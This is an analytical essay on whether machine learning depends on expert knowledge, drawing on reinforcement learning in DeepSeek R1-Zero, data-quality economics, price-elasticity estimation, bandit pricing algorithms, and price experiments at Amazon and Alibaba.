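Language models now provide a test outside games. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. An influential early example was R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model improved at reasoning without studying solutions written by people. During training, the model attempted problems, a program compared its answers with the correct ones or ran its code, and successful kinds of attempts became more likely. Over time the model began checking its own work and reconsidering its approach.

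The method closely fits Taddy's third element. The survey describes it as "integrating data generation and training in a single loop", which is almost his definition of an AI system that produces its own data. The method fits his first element less well, because a single general network learns mathematics and programming without anyone dividing them into parts for separate components.

Taddy's defenders can reply that people still supply the tasks and the checks. The DeepSeek researchers attribute their results to hard questions, a reliable way of verifying answers, and enough computing power. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that in the last stage of training R1, the finished model, they added a second network's ratings of how helpful and safe R1's answers were, since those qualities have no simple check. R1-Zero, despite its name, began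 as a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves.

This reply keeps part of Taddy's argument but changes the job he gives to experts. The support desk in his example might no longer need to map out every intention a customer could have. Someone who knows the business would still have to provide realistic problems and a reliable way to tell whether the customer's laptop worked afterwards. People may not keep this work, since a model that can solve hard problems may also learn to write and check them.

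### When AI's data are better than people's

Self-play worked in Go because the program could produce better games than people had. Cai's economic model, set out in *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), explores what would happen if the same were true across an economy. In each period, firms choose between a person and an AI system to estimate something that keeps changing, such as demand. The AI system can use the whole record of past decisions, while a person relies more on fresh information. Every decision then joins the record. An AI decision may be more accurate and still add less to the record, because much of it repeats what was already there. Wider use of AI makes the record worse if

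γ_A / γ_L < (γ_S + γ) / γ_S

Here γ_A and γ_L are the precision of the new information that AI and people gather, respectively, γ_S is the precision of public information, and γ is the quality of the existing record.

In the paper's "AlphaGo experiment", AI's fresh information is 100 times as precise as people's. A 5% fall in the cost of AI raises its use from zero to 100%. Better data make AI more productive, so more firms adopt it, which improves the data further. In the "ChatGPT experiment", AI's information is only 8% as good as people's. Nearly all firms adopt AI when its cost falls, but the data deteriorate, and AI's share of production settles at about 70%.

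The settings printed for the AlphaGo experiment don't produce the result described. With γ_A at 1 and both γ_L and γ_S at 0.01, the left side of the condition is 100, and the right side exceeds 100 whenever γ is above 0.99. The paper's graphs show γ at 1.2 and above, where the condition implies that wider use of AI would make the data worse, so one of the settings is probably misprinted. The mechanism doesn't depend on these numbers, because a separate theorem shows that low and high adoption can both sustain themselves if AI's advantage is large enough and firms' labour costs are similar enough.

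The 8% figure has a different weakness. It comes from experiments in which researchers trained each version of an image generator only on the previous version's output, and the images got worse. AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero also learned from their own output, but game results or answer checks separated good attempts from bad ones. The model uses a number fixed in advance for the quality of AI's information, but in these systems that quality depends heavily on whether the task has a reliable check.

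## Setting prices by experiment

Retail prices are a harder test of Taddy's argument than advertisements or games, because a bad price loses money and the price of one product affects the sales of others. But most shops have years of sales records, which one might reasonably expect to show how customers respond to prices.

### Why past sales mislead

A shop needs to know the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when a price rises by 1%. Managers usually change prices for a reason, and the reason often affects sales too. Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of beer at $10 in an ordinary week. Before a holiday it expects a rush, charges $11 and sells 120 cases. It would have sold 140 at $10, so the higher price reduced sales by 20. But in the shop's records, sales are 20 cases higher at $11 than at $10. A program that predicts sales only from prices would therefore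 predict higher sales at the higher price. According to FreightWaves, Taddy gave a similar warning in his 2022 talk, saying that machine learning applied to old records will find that revenue rises with prices.

Taddy's Oslo slides show the problem with real beer sales. A model with one elasticity for all beers gave −0.23, which he calls "tiny". If that were right, a 10% price rise would cut sales by about 2% and raise revenue by nearly 8%. Separate elasticities for each beer were noisy and centered around zero. Taddy then used the words in each beer's description, such as its brand and pack, so that each estimate could draw on data from similar beers. Combining all of this in one large prediction model still gave implausibly small elasticities, because the model had to account for demand and measure the effect of price at the same time.

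His solution, orthogonal machine learning, separates the two jobs:

1. Predict each beer's sales from the time of sale and the description, ignoring its price.
2. Predict its price from the same information.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual figures, using records held back from the fitting.
4. Measure how the leftover sales change with the leftover prices.

In the holiday example, the second step would predict the usual holiday price, so only unexpected price changes would count. The method works if the time and description capture everything that moved both prices and sales. Taddy says there is "no ground truth" to check the beer results against, and he defends them as "economically realistic".

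A large grocery experiment suggests that realism is a poor guide. In *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) studied an American chain that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks. The chain generally multiplied a product's last price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. In another 34 stores, managers set prices as usual.

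| Average elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stores with random prices | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| Other stores | −1.63 | −1.97 |

Here estimates from ordinary sales records overstated customers' response to prices, whereas Taddy thought his first beer estimate understated it. The overstatement may arise because managers offer discounts when shoppers are already keen to buy. Bray and colleagues tried to correct the ordinary estimates by controlling for promotions and using wholesale prices and other sources of accidental variation, but none of these methods convincingly removed the overstatement.

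The gap is large enough to reverse a pricing decision. With an elasticity of −2, a 10% price rise cuts revenue by about 9%, and with −0.34 it raises revenue by about 6.5%. In basic economic theory, a profit-maximising shop would never keep a price where the elasticity is between −1 and 0, because it could earn more by raising the price. Bray and colleagues therefore suspect that a researcher who got the right answer from ordinary records would probably discard it as implausible. Taddy's estimate of −0.23 for beer may be wrong, but its small size isn't enough to show that.

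### What random prices reveal

Random prices solve the problem because they are unrelated to holidays or a manager's expectations. Kasy (2026), in *Machine learning, causal inference, and economics*, argues that cause and effect are therefore already at the core of reinforcement learning. A bandit algorithm chooses each price using only the information available to it, so once an analyst accounts for that information, no hidden reason for the price can also explain the sale. Analysts usually can't do this for prices set by a manager, because the manager's reasons rarely appear in the sales records.

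In Kasy's example, a seller offers each customer a price, and the customer buys unless the price exceeds the most they would pay. If the prices are random, the share of customers who buy at a given price is a direct estimate of demand at that price.

Kasy also describes a way to learn about demand without varying the price. The seller secretly fixes a price and asks the customer to name the most they would pay. If the answer is at least as high as the secret price, the customer buys at the secret price. Otherwise there is no sale. The answer affects whether customers buy but not what they pay, so they do best by telling the truth. One truthful answer shows how a customer would respond to every possible price. Few supermarkets could sell groceries this way, but the method is an exception to Taddy's claim that learning requires constant experimentation.

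### A bandit for many prices

Even with only two possible prices for each product, a shop with 100 products has about 10³⁰ combinations to choose from. Taddy helped to develop an algorithm for this problem, which Mueller, Syrgkanis and Taddy (2018), in *Low-Rank Bandit Methods for High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing*, describe. They start with a simple model of demand in each period:

q = c − Bp + ε

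Here p is the list of N prices, q is the number of units sold of each product, c is the demand that doesn't depend on prices, and ε is random noise. B is a table showing how each price affects the sales of each product, so for 100 products it has 10,000 entries. The authors then assume that a small number of underlying factors, d, explain the systematic changes in demand:

q = Uz − UVUᵀp + ε

U describes each product by d features, which might be categories such as snacks or drinks. The d numbers in z give the baseline demand associated with each feature, and V is a d-by-d table of price effects. Both z and V can change from one period to the next. With four factors, V has only 16 entries, and expected revenue depends on the 100 prices only through four numbers, x = Uᵀp. The algorithm searches over those four numbers. In each period it follows these steps:

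1. It adds a small nudge in a random direction, giving x + δξ, where ξ is the direction and δ is the size of the nudge.
2. It finds the prices that match the nudged numbers and are closest to last period's prices, and charges them.
3. It observes the total revenue and moves x by η × revenue × ξ, where η is a small step size.
4. If x is now outside the range of permitted prices, it moves x back inside.

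Suppose there is one factor, with x at 10 and a nudge of 1 up or down. Revenue is $105 at 11 and $95 at 9, and η is 0.01. An upward nudge moves x up by 1.05, while a downward nudge moves it down by 0.95. The two are equally likely, so x rises by 0.05 on average. The algorithm drifts towards higher revenue without estimating the elasticities.

Mueller and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed set of prices. They prove that, when the features are known, regret grows no faster than a constant times T^(3/4) × √d, where T is the number of periods and d is the number of factors. With 100 products and four factors, √d is 2, whereas it would be 10 if d were the number of products. Learning can still be slow, because halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many periods. The proof also requires T to be greater than 9d²/4, which is 36 periods for four factors and 22,500 for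 100. If the shop changes prices weekly, 36 periods is about eight months and 22,500 is more than 430 years.

A second version estimates the features from sales when they are unknown. Its regret bound grows with d instead of √d and gets worse when noise hides the underlying factors. In simulations, though, this version did slightly better than the one given the true features, apparently because estimating them filtered out some noise.

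In simulations, both versions did much better than an ordinary bandit algorithm when there were many products and few factors. They also adapted when demand drifted or suddenly changed, and eventually earned more than the best fixed prices would have. The version that estimates features kept its advantage in some simulations that broke the model's assumptions.

Mueller and colleagues checked the assumption of a few factors against seven weeks of sales data on 1,340 products from the baking company Grupo Bimbo. One factor captured 97.1% of the variation, and three captured 99.9%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven weeks of data can contain at most seven factors, however many products there are. A single factor could also capture most of the variation because popular products stay popular from week to week. If each product's sales were the same every week, one factor would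 capture 100% of the variation, but the data would contain no information about how customers respond to prices.

### Price experiments at Amazon

*Science of price experimentation at Amazon* (Cooprider and Nassiri, 2023), the company's own account of its price tests, describes Pricing Labs, its system for testing new pricing policies. Amazon shows every customer the same price at a given moment, a constraint the simulations leave out, so it can't split visitors into two groups as MSN did with headlines. Instead, it applies a new policy to some products and keeps the old one for others.

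They write that these tests are "generally not used to measure price elasticity". Their purpose is to decide whether to adopt a new policy, such as an updated pricing algorithm. The random weekly changes Taddy described in his talk seem to have had a different purpose, since he presented them as a way to learn how customers respond to prices. Amazon may run both kinds of experiment, but the talk is known only from a journalist's summary.

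Switching each product between policies at random from day to day can shrink the standard error, a measure of the noise in an estimate, by about 60%. But a low price today can also raise tomorrow's sales, because a product that sells well appears more often in searches and recommendations. Amazon therefore often uses a crossover design, in which two groups of products swap policies halfway through and analysts discard the first week after each change. This still reduces the standard error by 40–50%. The pricing bandit's model, however, assumes that sales depend only on current prices, so it would attribute revenue produced by last week's prices to this week's price change.

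A price change can also affect sales of similar products. Suppose two stools sell 100 units each. A price cut on one raises its sales to 130 and reduces the other's to 80, so a comparison of the two suggests a gain of 50 units. If cutting both prices would raise sales to only 110 each, the real gain is 10 units per stool. In one Amazon experiment, a simple comparison gave an increase of 1,420 units a day. A method that separated out these spillovers gave estimates of 936 for the direct effect and about 404 for the sales lost by similar products.

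Amazon can reduce this bias by giving a whole cluster of similar products the same policy. Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* reports a 37% reduction, but in the paper that figure comes from one simulated case, and the average is 30%. On average, clustering also doubled the standard deviation of the estimates. In an experiment that was already short of data, clustering cut the chance of detecting a true 10% effect from 66% to 37%, according to Cooprider and Nassiri. The pricing bandit handles spillovers better because it learns from the total revenue of all products.

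### When short-term rewards mislead

A firm can run an accurate experiment and still pursue the wrong reward, as in Taddy's example of a firm that stops selling clothes to reduce its return rate. He told the same audience that he cares about what a customer does next and whether it leads to a long-term relationship. This is the problem of linking long-term rewards to short-term signals, which he left open in his slides.

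Prices are especially difficult to experiment with because customers learn from them. *The unintended consequences of tinkering with online prices* (2019) describes a large randomised experiment with promotions on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, said that offering customers different prices "may backfire in the long run" by changing how they behave.

A simulation in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) shows how this can happen. A shop offers each customer a discount of up to 25%, and customers come to expect the average of past discounts. Of the six policies Rawat compared, never discounting earned the most. Maximising the immediate profit from each customer earned 8.5% less and came last, just behind choosing discounts at random.

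The simulation also complicates Taddy's case for experiments. Rawat tried to rank the six policies using data from 500 runs in which the shop chose every discount at random. The ranking from one standard evaluation method had essentially no correlation with the true ranking (−0.04). Random discounts kept customers' expectations near the average, so the data contained very little about customers who had stopped expecting discounts. When the data came from seven policies, each followed for a whole run, the correlation rose to 0.70, although four of the six policies being ranked were among those seven. A shop may therefore have to test each pricing policy for a long period, because varying individual prices won't show the effect of a lasting change.

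More powerful optimisation doesn't fix a badly chosen reward. Rawat cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues showing that when a system can choose any policy, including random ones, raising its score on a substitute measure can lower the true reward, unless one of the two never varies.

### What reinforcement learning has earned

Some firms have nevertheless used reinforcement learning to set real prices. Rawat describes a system on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site, that began pricing thousands of products in 2018. It first learned from the past decisions of pricing specialists, an example of Taddy's warm start, because learning from scratch would have cost too much. The system's reward was revenue per visitor, since total revenue depended heavily on the number of visitors. In a clearance sale, it priced 500 luxury items and made a profit, while staff lost money on 2,000 similar items. Legal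 restrictions prevented the team from showing customers different prices at the same time, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the products.

A Chinese budget hotel chain tested a simpler system in five hotels in 2015. The algorithm chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, and a conventional program divided the rooms among types of booking. Revenue per available room was 11.8% higher than in a weighted combination of comparable hotels. Managers could understand a single recommended discount, which helped the chain start using the system.

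Improvements over an established method are typically smaller, about one or two percent across the deployments Rawat reviews. Meta's system for bidding on advertising space improved its main measure by 0.17% in a test with about 50 billion advertisement views. To collect the training data, Meta had randomly varied its bids by about 5% for two weeks on part of its traffic, which reduced performance there by about half a percent. It didn't let a partly trained system bid freely, because even slightly bad bids could lose millions of dollars within hours.

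The successful systems also control only a small part of a business. Meta's system adjusts an existing bidding formula, and the hotel system chose one number. Rawat finds that they work best when a firm makes the same decision very often, gets results quickly and can reverse its mistakes. He finds no confirmed uses in healthcare or macroeconomic policy, where experiments on live decisions are expensive or unsafe.

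### Whether machine learning became a commodity

Taddy expected that machine learning would become a cheap commodity but knowledge of a field would not. As evidence, he cited the low and mostly matching prices that Amazon, Microsoft and Google charged for services such as transcription and image classification. His forecast about machine learning has held up fairly well for the methods in this section. Tmall's pricing system used standard published algorithms, and the hotel's method kept little more than a running average of past results. These examples don't show who profits from large language models, which are much harder to build.

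Alibaba's DeepStock system for ordering stock is good evidence that knowledge of a field still helps. Its developers built in a rule from inventory theory:

order = max(target stock − stock on hand or on its way, 0)

A neural network chooses the target, and the rule turns it into an order. The rule reduced the number of combinations of settings the developers had to try before beating a competing method from 17 to 11 with one learning algorithm, and from 32 to 7 with another. By October 2025 the system managed more than 100,000 Tmall products. Alibaba estimates that the system reduced inventory by about 350 million yuan, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

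But this rule is standard theory, so Alibaba's competitors can use it too, though they may lack Alibaba's volume of sales. According to Rawat, almost all confirmed deployments come from a handful of very large technology companies and leading AI laboratories. These organizations have detailed records, engineers, and enough decisions for a tiny improvement to be worth a lot. A 0.2% gain is worth $20 million a year to a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but only $2,000 to a shop with $1 million. The shop would also struggle to detect such a small gain in an experiment.

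Experts may not keep the profits from their knowledge either. AI developers still need to buy expertise, as Mercor's hourly-paid experts show, but they pay a specialist once for an hour's work and can then sell the resulting model to every firm in the specialist's field.
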